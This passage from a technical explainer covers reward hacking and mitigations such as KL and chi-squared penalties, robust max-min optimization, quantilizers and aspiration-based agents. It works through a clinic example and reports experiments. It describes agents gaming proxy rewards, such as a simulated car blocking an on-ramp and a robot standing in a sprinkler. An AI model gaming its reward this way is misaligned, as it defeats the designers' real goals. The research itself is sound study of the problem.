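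Disagreement among the judges, which engineers often treat as a warning sign, reveals errors that differ between judges, but averaging reduces those errors anyway. Afrin and Shihab prove that no calculation on the judges' scores can reveal a shared error that varies from answer to answer. Suppose five judges give timetable A scores between 98 and 102. The clinic would see these scores if A were worth 100 and the judges were accurate, but also if A were worth −200 and all five overrated it by about 300. In both cases the variance penalty is tiny and the minimum is 98.

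Telling the two cases apart requires evidence from outside the panel. A single outside check isn't enough if it has random errors, because those errors look exactly like an error that all the judges share. Afrin and Shihab therefore compare the judges with two checks whose errors are unrelated, such as an exact answer key and a separate model. They use this comparison to derive a certificate, which is an upper limit on how much a search can overrate its choice. On the mathematics problems, the limit was too loose to be informative. They had 80 pairs of answers and estimate that they needed about 100,000. For the clinic, an outside check would be the patients' health a year later, but the receptionists' records contain only about three days of timetable A for every 300.

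## Staying close to a trusted policy

The receptionists rarely use timetable A, so there is little data on how it affects patients, but its rarity is also a reason to be wary of it. An agent that is reluctant to do what experienced people seldom do may avoid A without knowing what is wrong with it. Engineers create this reluctance by penalizing the agent for its distance from a reference policy. Many people who train language models on human preferences do this, using the model from before reinforcement learning as the reference. The penalty that Coste and colleagues added to their ensembles was of this kind.

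### Paying for distance

A policy's *occupancy measure* describes both what an agent does and where it ends up. It gives the share of time the agent spends taking action *a* in state *s*, with later steps counting for less:

μ(*s*, *a*) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ · P(the agent is in *s* and takes *a* at step *t*), summed over *t* = 0, 1, 2, …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The shares add up to 1, and the policy's expected reward is the sum of μ(*s*, *a*) · R(*s*, *a*). In a one-step choice like the clinic's, the occupancy measure is the probability of each option.

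The penalized agent picks the policy π that maximizes

expected proxy reward − λ · D(π, reference policy),

where D is a divergence and λ sets the strength of the penalty. When λ is zero this is ordinary maximization, and as λ grows the agent comes closer to copying the reference.

If D is KL divergence, the best policy for a one-step choice gives each option a probability proportional to *q*(*a*) · exp(V1(*a*)/λ), where *q* is the base distribution. At λ = 10, A's weight is 0.01 × e¹⁰ = 220, compared with 208 for B, 74 for C and 16 for D, so the software runs A on 42 percent of days and average health is −61. At λ = 20, it still runs A on 9 percent of days, and average health is 19. The receptionists achieved 39.5, and no value of λ does better. Average health is 38.0 at λ = 100 and reaches 39.5 only in the limit as λ grows, where the software has stopped optimizing.

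### The adversary inside the penalty

In *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022) prove that an agent penalized for moving away from a trusted policy acts as if it were playing against an adversary who alters the reward. This links the penalty to choosing by the worst case. The proof uses convex duality, which rewrites a convex penalty as the result of a maximization. For a KL penalty and a one-step choice, the argument is as follows.

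1. Let an adversary subtract Δ(*a*) from the reward of each option, at a price. Its net gain is G = Σ π(*a*)Δ(*a*) − λ[Σ *q*(*a*) exp(Δ(*a*)/λ) − 1]. The first sum is what the agent loses, and the rest is the price.
2. Setting the derivative with respect to each Δ(*a*) to zero gives π(*a*) = *q*(*a*) exp(Δ(*a*)/λ). The adversary's best choice is therefore Δ(*a*) = λ log(π(*a*)/*q*(*a*)).
3. With this choice the price is zero, because the probabilities in π add up to 1. What remains is G = λ Σ π(*a*) log(π(*a*)/*q*(*a*)), which is the KL penalty.
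4. The penalized agent therefore maximizes, over π, the minimum over Δ of Σ π(*a*)[V1(*a*) − Δ(*a*)] + λ[Σ *q*(*a*) exp(Δ(*a*)/λ) − 1].

The adversary's best move costs it nothing, so a hard limit can replace the price without changing the game:

Σ *q*(*a*) exp(Δ(*a*)/λ) ≤ 1.

This inequality defines a set of altered rewards, and the policy earns at least its penalized score under every reward in the set. When an agent acts repeatedly, the inequality applies separately in each state.

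The exponential penalizes large cuts heavily, so the adversary has to raise some rewards to lower others. At a strength of 10, its best move lowers A by 37.5 points and B by 7.5, and raises C by 12.5 and D by 22.5. Every timetable is then worth 62.5, so the software is indifferent between them. Brekelmans and colleagues find the same pattern in a small grid world where an agent collects a reward and tries to avoid water. When the agent is next to the goal, the adversary lowers the reward for stepping towards it and raises the reward for stepping towards the water.

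The limit also caps the cut to any single option at λ log(1/*q*(*a*)). For A the cap is 46 points at a strength of 10, but V1 overstates A's value for health by 300. Neither V2 nor V3 is in the set at any strength, because the exponential is convex and the sum therefore exceeds 1 whenever the average of Δ over the receptionists' days is positive. A utility can be in the set only if it gives the reference policy at least as high an average as the proxy does. Adding 254 points to V2 for every option would bring it into the set at a strength of 10 without changing the preferences it represents. But the rule would then guarantee only that average health is at least −191 on the original scale, which is barely better than running A every day.

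### Correlated proxies

The KL set comes from the form of the penalty, not from any belief about how the proxy goes wrong. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from the belief that designers choose a proxy because it tracks their goal in the behaviour they have in mind. In a traffic simulator, for example, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes because people who drive normally get home sooner when traffic moves faster. Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy *correlated* if its correlation ρ with the true reward is positive over the states and actions of the reference policy. The two rewards may differ by any amount elsewhere.

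They use the strict definition of reward hacking, which measures it against the reference policy. In the simulator, a self-driving car learns to stop permanently on the on-ramp. Highway traffic then flows freely and average speed rises, but the cars behind it never reach their destinations.

Their main theorem limits how bad this can get. For any policy that visits only states and actions the reference policy also visits,

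true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/ρ) · [proxy gain / σ_proxy − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)].

A gain is an improvement over the reference policy, and each σ is the standard deviation of the corresponding reward under the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² between the two occupancy measures is the average of (density ratio − 1)² under the reference.

The proof uses standard units for both rewards, with Z for the true reward and Y for the proxy. Under the reference policy, the error Y − ρZ has mean 0 and variance 1 − ρ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to a new occupancy measure can't change the average of any quantity by more than its standard deviation times √χ². The new policy's average of Y − ρZ is therefore at most √((1 − ρ²)χ²), and rearranging gives the theorem. The bound can't exceed √χ² times (1 − √(1 − ρ²))/ρ, which increases with ρ, so the factor 1/ρ doesn't favour weak proxies.

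Maximizing the right-hand side is equivalent to maximizing the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ = σ_proxy · √(1 − ρ²). The reference policy scores zero, so if the assumed correlation is right, an agent that finds the maximum never does worse than the reference. It may not do better, though. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a positive bound.

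The theorem uses chi-squared because a correlation constrains the squares of the errors, and so does Cauchy–Schwarz. A comparable bound with KL would also need the errors to have light tails. Chi-squared also charges more for rare actions, since each action's charge grows with its density ratio, while under KL it grows only with the logarithm. (A stricter method is to cap the density ratio outright.)

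The occupancy measure matters because small changes in behaviour can accumulate. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty on action probabilities alone, whatever the divergence, can guarantee an improvement. In their counterexample, the reference policy has a small probability at each step of moving permanently from one state to a worse one. This probability is 1 percent when the discount factor is 0.99. An agent that moves with probability 2 percent has almost the same action probabilities, with a KL divergence of 0.004 in the first state. But the worse state's share of the time the agent spends in the two states rises from a half to two thirds. An agent that gives a diabetic patient slightly too little insulin at each dose does similar damage.

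A language model that writes one answer to one prompt makes a one-step choice, so penalties on actions and on occupancy are the same. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two penalties to differ for models that hold long conversations or use tools.

### The worst case over every correlated reward

The theorem gives a valid lower bound, but not the highest possible one. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, compute the exact worst case. Their ambiguity set contains every reward function with a fixed mean, a fixed standard deviation, and correlation ρ with the proxy under the reference policy. The agent maximizes its lowest expected reward over this set.

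They use Lagrange multipliers to find the adversary's choice, but splitting two quantities gives the same answer faster. Let *m* be the policy's average proxy reward in standard units.

1. Any reward in the set, in standard units, equals ρY + √(1 − ρ²) · U, where U has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the proxy Y. The adversary is free to choose U.
2. The policy's density ratio equals 1 + *m*Y + W, where W is also uncorrelated with Y. Since the variance of the density ratio is χ², the variance of W is χ² − *m*².
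3. The policy's expected reward is therefore ρ*m* + √(1 − ρ²) times the average of U · W under the reference.
4. The adversary makes that average as low as possible by choosing U opposite to W, which gives −√(χ² − *m*²).

Liu and colleagues' theorem follows. If the true reward is in the set, and the policy visits only what the reference visits, then in standard deviations of the true reward

true gain ≥ ρ*m* − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − *m*²).

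Laidlaw and colleagues penalize every departure from the reference policy. Liu and colleagues subtract *m*² before applying the penalty, because the correlation already determines how a shift in the direction of the proxy affects the true reward. Relative to the proxy gain in standard units, their penalty has weight √(1 − ρ²)/ρ, which grows without limit as the correlation weakens, while Laidlaw and colleagues' has weight √(1 − ρ²), which never exceeds 1. The two bounds are positive for exactly the same policies, but Liu and colleagues' newer bound is never lower.

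If the clinic removes A, V1 and V2 have a correlation of 0.14 on the receptionists' remaining days. The max-min policy then runs B on 53 percent of days and C on the rest, which raises the average count from 50.8 to 60.7. The theorem guarantees that this policy adds 0.42 points of health, exactly the gain under V2, while Laidlaw and colleagues' bound guarantees 0.21. Running B every day would raise the count to 70 but lower health from 41.9 to 40. A weak correlation can therefore justify some optimization, though the guaranteed benefit is small.

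### Experiments with a chi-squared penalty

Nobody can directly calculate the density ratio between two occupancy measures except in small examples, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish the agent's states and actions from the reference policy's, and derive the ratio from the classifier's output. They tested their algorithm, ORPO, on five tasks.

- In the traffic simulator, the reference policy imitates a standard model of human driving.
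- In a simulated pandemic, the agent sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out political costs. The reference imitates a mixture of real government strategies and hand-written ones.
- In a diabetes simulator, the true reward is the patient's health and the proxy puts the cost of insulin first. The reference imitates a standard insulin controller.
- In a grid world, a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler from which all the tomatoes look watered.
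- A language model with 1.4 billion parameters learns from a reward model with 70 million, while one with 8 billion serves as the true reward.

Their table of true rewards gives the median over five random seeds. The occupancy columns below are for states and actions together.

| Task | Reference | Proxy alone | KL on actions | KL on occupancy | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
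|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | **−1.15** | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | **−11.17** | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | **−47.6** | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | **9.17** | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | **16.94** | – |

Optimizing the proxy alone led to reward hacking in all five settings. Penalizing occupancy instead of actions helped most with glucose, where small dosing errors add up. Chi-squared usually beat KL, but the best pandemic result, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on states alone. For the language model, the average difference was small, but chi-squared was more reliable. When another model compared the answers with the reference model's, the chi-squared versions won 52 to 54 percent of the time across the five seeds. The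 KL versions won 12 to 54 percent of the time, because one had hacked the reward.

These results show that a good penalty strength exists, but they don't show that a designer could find it. Laidlaw and colleagues chose each strength using the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have. In the traffic task, the best strength was a fifth of the proxy's standard deviation. The theorem gives a penalty that weak only if the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is about 0.98. At a quarter of the best strength, the cars blocked the on-ramp again.

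### Experiments with the max-min algorithm

Liu and colleagues ran their algorithm on the same five tasks, also with five seeds. They compared it with ORPO, a version of ORPO whose classifier trains longer, and, for the language model, an ensemble of reward models. For each task they tried several values of ρ and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The worst-case figures below are in standard deviations of the reward, on a scale where the reference policy scores 0.

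| Task | Chosen ρ | True return: reference | True return: ORPO | True return: max-min | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −1,004 | **−666** | −750 | −19,600 | **−268** |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −12.0 | −12.8 | **−11.0** | −5,310,000 | **−63** |
| Glucose (true return in thousands) | 0.9 | −79.7 | −49.7 | **−48.2** | −27.5 | **−1.7** |
| Tomatoes | 0.4 | 5.96 | **9.10** | 8.24 | −1.51 | **−1.37** |
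| Language model | 0.4 | 15.97 | **16.51** | 16.32 | −1.84 | **−0.10** |

The max-min policies have much better worst cases than ORPO's on most tasks, and they beat the reference policy on true return in all five. ORPO has a higher true return than max-min on three tasks, though its penalty strength was again chosen using the true reward. The ensemble reached 16.12 on the language task, only slightly above the reference. Training ORPO's classifier for longer also improved ORPO's worst case, which reached −1.09 on the tomato task, better than max-min's. In the original version, the classifier's loss on the traffic task stayed near 1.4, about what guessing would give.

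However, every worst-case figure in the table is negative, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that any of these policies beats its reference, even if the assumed correlation is right. A perfect optimizer could always score at least 0 by keeping the reference policy, so the training must have fallen well short of the max-min solution.

Results were similar at other values of ρ. Liu and colleagues report true returns for nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 on the four tasks other than the language model, and the max-min policy did worse than the reference in 23 of the 36 cases. In the pandemic task, a ρ of 0.1 gave −18.5, far below the reference's −12.0, even though a lower ρ should in theory make the agent more cautious. In the tomato task, ORPO scored below 1 at every regularization strength its theorem recommends for the same nine correlations, compared with 5.96 for the reference.

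Choosing ρ by the worst-case return doesn't require the true reward, and on every task it picked a value whose policy beat the reference. But it scores each policy against the adversary for its own ρ, and a higher ρ usually means a weaker adversary. On the glucose task it chose 0.9, although the policy trained at 0.8 kept the patients healthier.

Liu and colleagues also tested a version that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. The adversary can change only the weights, which rules out far-fetched rewards. When the evaluation used only the proxy's features, this version's worst-case result was positive in both the traffic and pandemic tasks, at 0.20 and 0.65. The results fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when the evaluation also included features of the true reward that the proxy lacked, which were commuting time in the traffic task and political cost in the pandemic task. As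 with the clinic's list of attributes, the protection depended on someone listing the right values.

### Testing the assumption on the clinic

With A available again, V1's correlation under the receptionists' frequencies is −0.41 with V2 and −0.70 with V3. V1 is therefore not a correlated proxy for either, and neither theorem gives the clinic a guarantee. The next table shows what happens if the clinic uses the rules anyway, assuming a correlation of 0.5.

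| Rule | A | B | C | D | Count | Health | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receptionists | 1% | 19% | 50% | 30% | 51 | 39.5 | 37 |
| KL, strength 10 | 42% | 40% | 14% | 3% | 79 | −61 | 41 |
| KL, strength 15 | 17% | 44% | 30% | 9% | 66 | 1 | 35 |
| KL, strength 20 | 9% | 39% | 38% | 14% | 61 | 19 | 34 |
| Chi-squared, ρ = 0.5 | 7% | 64% | 29% | 0% | 66 | 23 | 29 |
| Max-min, ρ = 0.5 | 5% | 50% | 44% | 0% | 63 | 29 | 31 |

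Chi-squared limits the damage, reaching the same count as a KL penalty of strength 15 while running A less than half as often. But both robust policies do worse than the receptionists on health and speed. The max-min policy loses 10 points of health, whereas it would be certain to gain 12 if the correlation with health really were 0.5.

If the chi-squared penalty is made strong enough, the software copies the receptionists exactly. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the gain in the count can't exceed the count's standard deviation, 11.4, times √χ², so this happens at any strength above 11.4. Copying the receptionists protects the patients, but it also means the clinic doesn't need the software.

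The assumed correlation does more harm here than the form of the rule. With the correct correlation of −0.41, the max-min formula would lead the software to reduce the count by dropping A and running B less often, which would raise average health to 41.8. The sign of the correlation also doesn't determine whether plain maximization is harmful. V1's correlation is lower with V3 than with V2, but the maximizer's choice, A, is the best timetable for speed.

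### States the reference never visits

Both theorems exclude policies that reach situations the reference never reaches. A correlation measured under the reference places no limit on rewards in those situations, so an adversary could make them as low as it liked. If the receptionists had never run A, the penalty on it would be infinite and the software would never choose it. The software would also never try a new timetable, even one that was better for everyone.

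A trained agent may not stay within this limit, because training uses only an estimate of the density ratio. In the traffic task, ORPO's policy spent about 0.04 percent of its time in states and actions that Liu and colleagues didn't find in the reference policy's record, and the max-min policy spent none. They left these visits out of the worst-case returns, which would otherwise have no lower bound. They found no such visits in the pandemic and glucose tasks, but caution that the classifier may have missed rare events.

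### Finding the correlation

Designers who learn a reward from data have some evidence about the correlation ρ. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the learned reward's mean squared error under the reference policy is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, ρ is at least 1 − ε. A reward model that predicts people's ratings of the reference policy's answers well therefore meets the condition, as long as the ratings measure what the designers want.

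For other proxies, Liu and colleagues suggest obtaining the true reward for a sample of the reference policy's actions, calculating a confidence interval for the correlation ρ, and training with the interval's lower end. Without such evidence, they recommend starting with a moderate value, since 0.3 to 0.4 worked well across a range of evaluations in the traffic and tomato tasks. They also propose minimizing the greatest regret over all possible values of ρ, but leave this for future work.

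Rare disasters make a sample misleading. Suppose the manager picks 50 of the receptionists' days at random and compares the count with the patients' health a year later. The chance that none of the 50 is a day with A is 61 percent. A typical sample without A shows a correlation of about 0.14, and the usual 95 percent interval runs from about −0.15 to 0.40, well above the true −0.41. The manager would need about 300 days of health records to have a 95 percent chance of including even one day with A.

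## Quantilizers and agents that aim for a target

A high enough proxy score can outweigh a penalty for leaving the reference policy. If timetable A completed 1,000 appointments instead of 100, the clinic's software would run A almost every day even with a KL penalty of strength 10. A *quantilizer* limits how far the agent can move from the reference policy, whatever the scores are. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a 2016 workshop paper while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk. MIRI's *New paper* summarizes it.

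### Sampling from the top share

A quantilizer ranks its options by proxy utility, keeps only the top share *q* of the base distribution, and picks at random from that share. Write *b*(*a*) for the base frequency of option *a*. The agent goes down the ranking until the frequencies add up to *q*. It takes each option above that point with probability

π(*a*) = *b*(*a*)/*q*,

gives the option at the cut-off whatever probability is left, and never takes an option below it. With *q* = 1 the agent copies the reference policy. As *q* shrinks, it approaches a maximizer that considers only options in the base distribution.

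Suppose the clinic sets *q* to 0.1. Timetable A makes up 0.01 of that 0.1 and B makes up the other 0.09, so the software runs A on 10 percent of days and B on 90 percent. The expected count is 73. A KL penalty tuned to give the same expected count would run A on 29 percent of days.

A quantilizer uses only the order of the V1 scores, so the software would still run A on 10 percent of days even if A completed 1,000 appointments. Like the penalties, a quantilizer doesn't need a list of rival utilities.

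### What the cap guarantees

An option's *hidden cost* is the amount by which the proxy overstates its true utility. If health is what matters, the hidden cost is 300 points for A, 30 for B, and 11.8 on average over the receptionists' days. Taylor proved that if hidden costs are never negative, a quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution.

1. By construction, π(*a*) is at most *b*(*a*)/*q* for every option.
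2. Multiplying both sides by the hidden cost c(*a*) and adding up over the options gives Σ π(*a*)c(*a*) ≤ (1/*q*) Σ *b*(*a*)c(*a*).

For the clinic, the average hidden harm is 0.1 × 300 + 0.9 × 30 = 57 points, below the limit of 118. It would reach 118 only if A caused all of the receptionists' hidden harm. Average health is 73 − 57 = 16, far better than the maximizer's −200 but well below the receptionists' 39.5. This is still reward hacking in the strict sense, though the cap has limited the damage.

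Taylor's second theorem is that no other rule with the same guarantee has a higher expected proxy utility. Suppose a rule keeps expected cost to at most 1/*q* times the base level for *every* possible cost function. One such function assigns a cost of 1 to a single option *a* and 0 to all the others, so the rule must take *a* with probability at most *b*(*a*)/*q*. Since *a* could be any option, every option has such a cap. A rule gets the most expected proxy utility under these caps by giving each option its maximum probability, starting from the top of the ranking, until the probabilities add up to 1, which is what a quantilizer does.

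Taylor's theorem is that no rule can improve on quantilizing if the only thing known about the true cost is that the base policy keeps it low on average. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* considers this theorem the important part of Taylor's work, since engineers already train language models to stay close to a base policy.

If the clinic suspected that the highest counts were the least trustworthy, it could do better by also discarding the top 1 percent of the distribution. With *q* = 0.1 it would then run B every day, for a count of 70 and a health score of 40. An answer to the question *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end of the distribution?* confirms that trimming the top can be optimal if the proxy becomes inaccurate quickly enough. The ordinary quantilizer does not assume that the proxy fails this way, so it keeps A.

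### When hidden errors can also be gains

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, asks when quantilizing gives the best guarantee. In what he calls a *robust reward problem*, the true utility is the sum of an explicit reward, which the agent sees, and an implicit reward, which it doesn't. The agent also has demonstrations, which are *k-adequate* if the implicit reward averages at least −*k* over them. This assumes that a good teacher demonstrates whatever the instructions leave out. The agent seeks the best worst-case utility over all implicit rewards that meet this condition, and which rule achieves it depends on how large the implicit losses and gains can be.

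If there are only hidden costs, a quantilizer gives the best guarantee, which is its expected proxy utility minus *k*/*q*. If health is what matters, *k* is 11.8 for the clinic.

| *q* | A | B | C | D | Count | Health | Speed | Guaranteed health |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 19% | 50% | 30% | 51.3 | 39.5 | 37.0 | **39.5** |
| 0.7 | 1% | 27% | 71% | 0% | 56.1 | **40.1** | 34.9 | 39.3 |
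| 0.2 | 5% | 95% | 0% | 0% | 71.5 | 28.0 | 22.0 | 12.5 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0% | 73.0 | 16.0 | 24.0 | −45.0 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100.0 | −200.0 | 60.0 | −1,080.0 |

The highest guarantee is at *q* = 1, so a clinic that knew *k* would copy the receptionists. It should quantilize only if the hidden cost is smaller. For *k* between 4.3 and 11.3, the best choice is *q* = 0.7, and between 0.3 and 4.3 it is *q* = 0.2. Below 0.3, running A every day gives the best guarantee.

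A small, fixed limit on hidden gains weakens the guarantee but leaves the quantilizer optimal. If speed is what matters, the clinic needs this version because V1 understates D by 2 points.

Now suppose hidden gains can be any size but no hidden loss exceeds 50 points. Running A every day guarantees 100 − 50 = 50, and copying the receptionists guarantees 39.5. The 0.1-quantilizer guarantees only 73 − 50 = 23. It never runs D, so an adversary can give D a hidden gain large enough to keep the receptionists' average acceptable and give everything else the full 50-point loss. Carey proves that the best guarantee in such cases always comes from either plain optimization or imitation. For the clinic, assuming a limit of 50 would be a bad mistake, because A's hidden loss for health is 300.

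If hidden gains and hidden costs can both be arbitrarily large, only exact imitation has any guarantee. For example, D could have a hidden gain of 1,000 points because open afternoons catch outbreaks early, while B could have a hidden cost of 1,500 because its days are fully booked. The two nearly cancel over the receptionists' days, leaving an average gain of 15 points. The 0.1-quantilizer drops D, runs B on 90 percent of days, and loses an average of 1,350 points. MIRI lists as a known weakness that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low value.

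The costs-only assumption is reasonable for a narrow task in which the proxy is an optimistic measure of success. It is hard to defend for decisions with large side effects, because those effects can be good as well as bad.

### Early experiments and best-of-n sampling

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Tom Everitt and colleagues analyze an agent whose reward signal is false in some states. Their quantilizing agent picks at random among the states whose observed reward meets a threshold. If 100 states show a reward of at least 0.8 and 10 of them are corrupt, with a true reward of zero, the agent gets a true reward of at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 on average. A maximizer might settle in a corrupt state and get no true reward. The method needs many good states for each corrupt one, and it helps less when the agent spends most of its time travelling between rewarding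 states.

Carey ran the first experiments with human demonstrations, on three altered video games.

- In Mountain Car, the true goal is to reach a finishing line quickly, but the proxy rewards being far to the right. The experimenter played 901 demonstration games.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot should stay upright and move forward, but the proxy rewards leaning forward. There were 3,835 demonstrations.
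- In Video Pinball, the proxy is the score, which a player can raise indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The true reward penalizes this trick. The 380 demonstrations came from a public dataset.

Carey trained neural networks to imitate the top-scoring share of the demonstrations. In all three games, a reinforcement learner trained on the proxy got a high proxy score but a low true score, which the quantilizers beat. In Hopper, the quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 also did much better than an imitator of all the demonstrations, but in the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The costs-only assumption held only in Video Pinball, so the theory didn't predict where the method would work. Each network also only approximated the intended distribution, so the guarantee didn't strictly apply.

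Best-of-*n* sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of *n* answers, is similar to quantilizing. It makes no answer more than *n* times as likely as it was under the original model, so the expected hidden cost is at most *n* times the base level. If the clinic's software drew ten timetables from the receptionists' habits and ran the one with the highest count, it would run A on 9.6 percent of days, for an average count of 71 and a health score of 18.

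*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies the *hacking threshold*, the amount of selection beyond which the true reward starts to fall. Its algorithm finds the threshold exactly in a toy problem where the true reward is known. For health at the clinic, the threshold is *q* = 0.7, but the software can't find it from V1.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests a scoring model that picks among actions proposed by a robot's control model. As the number of candidates grew, the scoring model increasingly picked actions it had overrated. The researchers then tried a softer rule that picks at random among the 75 candidates but favours those with high scores. The better settings raised the share of tasks completed safely by about 8 to 9 percentage points, from 43.8 percent without steering, an improvement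 the researchers call modest. Very soft selection lost most of that gain, and no single setting was best for both safe completion and violations under every type of error. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead proposes lowering an answer's score when the reward model's estimate is likely to be uncertain, because reward models may be accurate only on typical answers.

### Finding a base distribution and choosing *q*

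Demski and Garrabrant find quantilizing appealing because nobody has to trust any individual action. If only one apple in a large heap is rotten, a random pick is very likely safe. But they ask where a trusted distribution would come from. The obvious source is a model trained to predict what people do, but it may also have learned from careless or malicious people. Asking such a model for unusually capable behaviour moves its output further from the ordinary cases that made the distribution trustworthy.

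A very accurate model causes a different problem. If it could predict exactly which timetable the receptionists would choose on a given day, its distribution would contain only that timetable, and the quantilizer would have no alternatives to choose from.

Good options also have to be common enough in the base distribution. If people succeed at a task a quarter of the time, and the proxy scores successes above failures, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.25 succeeds every time and at most quadruples the hidden harm. If only one attempt in a billion would succeed, *q* has to be about a billionth, and the guarantee is almost useless.

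Demski and Garrabrant also object that somebody will be tempted to lower *q* because doing so seems to improve performance. Each reduction also raises the risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning. In the clinic example, lowering *q* from 0.2 to 0.01 raises the count from 71.5 to 100 but lowers health from 28 to −200.

Carey's formula is a partial reply, because it gives the best *q* for any assumed *k*. It can also tolerate some error in *k*. Suppose the manager estimates the hidden cost from a sample of health records that by chance includes no day with A. A typical estimate would be 8.9 instead of 11.8, and the formula would give *q* = 0.7. Average health would be 40.1, slightly better than the receptionists achieve. However, this works only if the manager knows to check health.

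### Many decisions in a row

A quantilizer that makes a new choice every day can end up behaving very differently from the reference policy. Suppose running A two days in a row would close the clinic. If the receptionists chose independently each day, they would run A on both days in one pair out of 10,000. The software runs A on a tenth of days, so it would do so in one pair out of 100. Over *n* days, a sequence of choices can be up to 10ⁿ times as likely under the software as under the receptionists.

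This doesn't matter if each day's hidden cost is independent of the others, because the total is then still at most ten times the base level. The danger comes from costs that depend on a combination of actions. For example, a program might buy or sell one share every minute while another computer records the trades as ones and zeros and eventually runs the record as software. The program could write any software through its choice of trades, even though it would make each trade at most twice as likely as a coin toss would.

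Applying the quantilizer to whole sequences restores the guarantee but reduces performance. If the clinic picked at random from the top tenth of the receptionists' possible whole years, ranked by total count, the average day would have about 52.3 appointments, compared with 51.3 for the receptionists.

### A few bits of optimization, and the cost in performance

Another objection is that a quantilizer with *q* = 2⁻ⁿ is nearly equivalent to a perfect maximizer that can output only *n* bits. Suppose both have the same numbered list of random draws from the base distribution. About one draw in 2ⁿ belongs to the top fraction *q*, so the maximizer can expect to find one within a few times 2ⁿ draws, and that draw's number takes roughly *n* bits to write down. People who doubt that restricting a powerful AI system's output would make it safe should therefore doubt quantilizers too.

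The argument is right about performance, but how worrying it is depends on *n*. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 corresponds to about 3.3 bits, enough to choose among ten things a person might have done anyway. One with a *q* of one billionth corresponds to about 30 bits, and its cost guarantee is already very weak.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects quantilizers and satisficers on more practical grounds, arguing that they restrict an agent's planning across the board and significantly reduce its performance. It concludes that "we do not expect it will be a cost-effective safety mitigation", and adds that few designs with limited optimization have been tried in frontier systems.

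How much expected value a quantilizer gives up depends on the base distribution. Best-of-n sampling, a mild form of quantilizing, improves on the model it samples from. A quantilizer gives up much more when the task requires something that the base distribution almost never contains. DeepMind's judgment is convincing for such tasks, which are also the ones where the safety guarantee is weakest.

Quantilizers are also hard to implement when *q* is very small. For a moderate *q* such as 0.1, one can draw 1,000 actions, keep the best 100 and pick one of those at random. But for a *q* of a billionth, this would take billions of draws. An author at Forethought, a research organization, says in a comment on its newsletter that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

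### Meeting a target in expectation

Unlike quantilizers, *aspiration-based* agents don't prefer higher proxy scores. The user specifies which results are acceptable, and the agent acts so that its expected result is one of them. *[Aspiration-based designs] 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* presents the simplest version, in which the expected total of one quantity has to equal a given number.

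For example, suppose the clinic wants an expected total of 114 appointments over Monday and Tuesday, and completes 50 on Monday. The expected number for Tuesday then has to be 64. With probability 0.8 the doctors are well, and Tuesday's timetables can achieve anything from 40 to 100 appointments. Otherwise one doctor is ill, and the range is 20 to 60. The expected number for Tuesday can therefore be anything from 36 to 92, and 64 is halfway between them. The agent sets its new target at the same relative position in whichever range applies, which is 70 if the doctors are well and 40 if one is ill. Since 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40 = 64, the agent meets the original target. It can always do this if the target was feasible at the start.

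*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several quantities. For example, a user could ask for ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, at no more than one euro each. The acceptable results form a convex set, and so do the results the agent can achieve from each state. The achievable sets have complicated shapes, so the algorithm replaces each with a simpler one inside it. With two quantities, this is a triangle whose corners are the expected results of three reference policies. The agent then shifts and shrinks its target set to fit inside the triangle for each state it reaches. Dima and colleagues prove that this meets any feasible target in expectation, as long as the agent has a correct model of a finite environment in which no state can recur. The preparation time grows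 only in proportion to the number of possible transitions.

A target alone doesn't keep the clinic's patients safe. Suppose the target is an average count of 55. The software can meet it exactly by running B on a quarter of days and C on the rest, which gives a health score of 43.8. Running A on a quarter of days and D on the rest also meets the target exactly, but gives a health score of −21.5.

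Dima and colleagues regard this freedom as an advantage because the agent can use it to apply further safety criteria, such as a preference for more conservative behaviour. A maximizer usually has only one best policy, so it can't take such preferences into account. But the criteria are heuristics, and the proof covers only whether the agent meets its target. The protection also depends on the user setting a moderate target, since a target of 100 appointments a day would force the software to run A every day.

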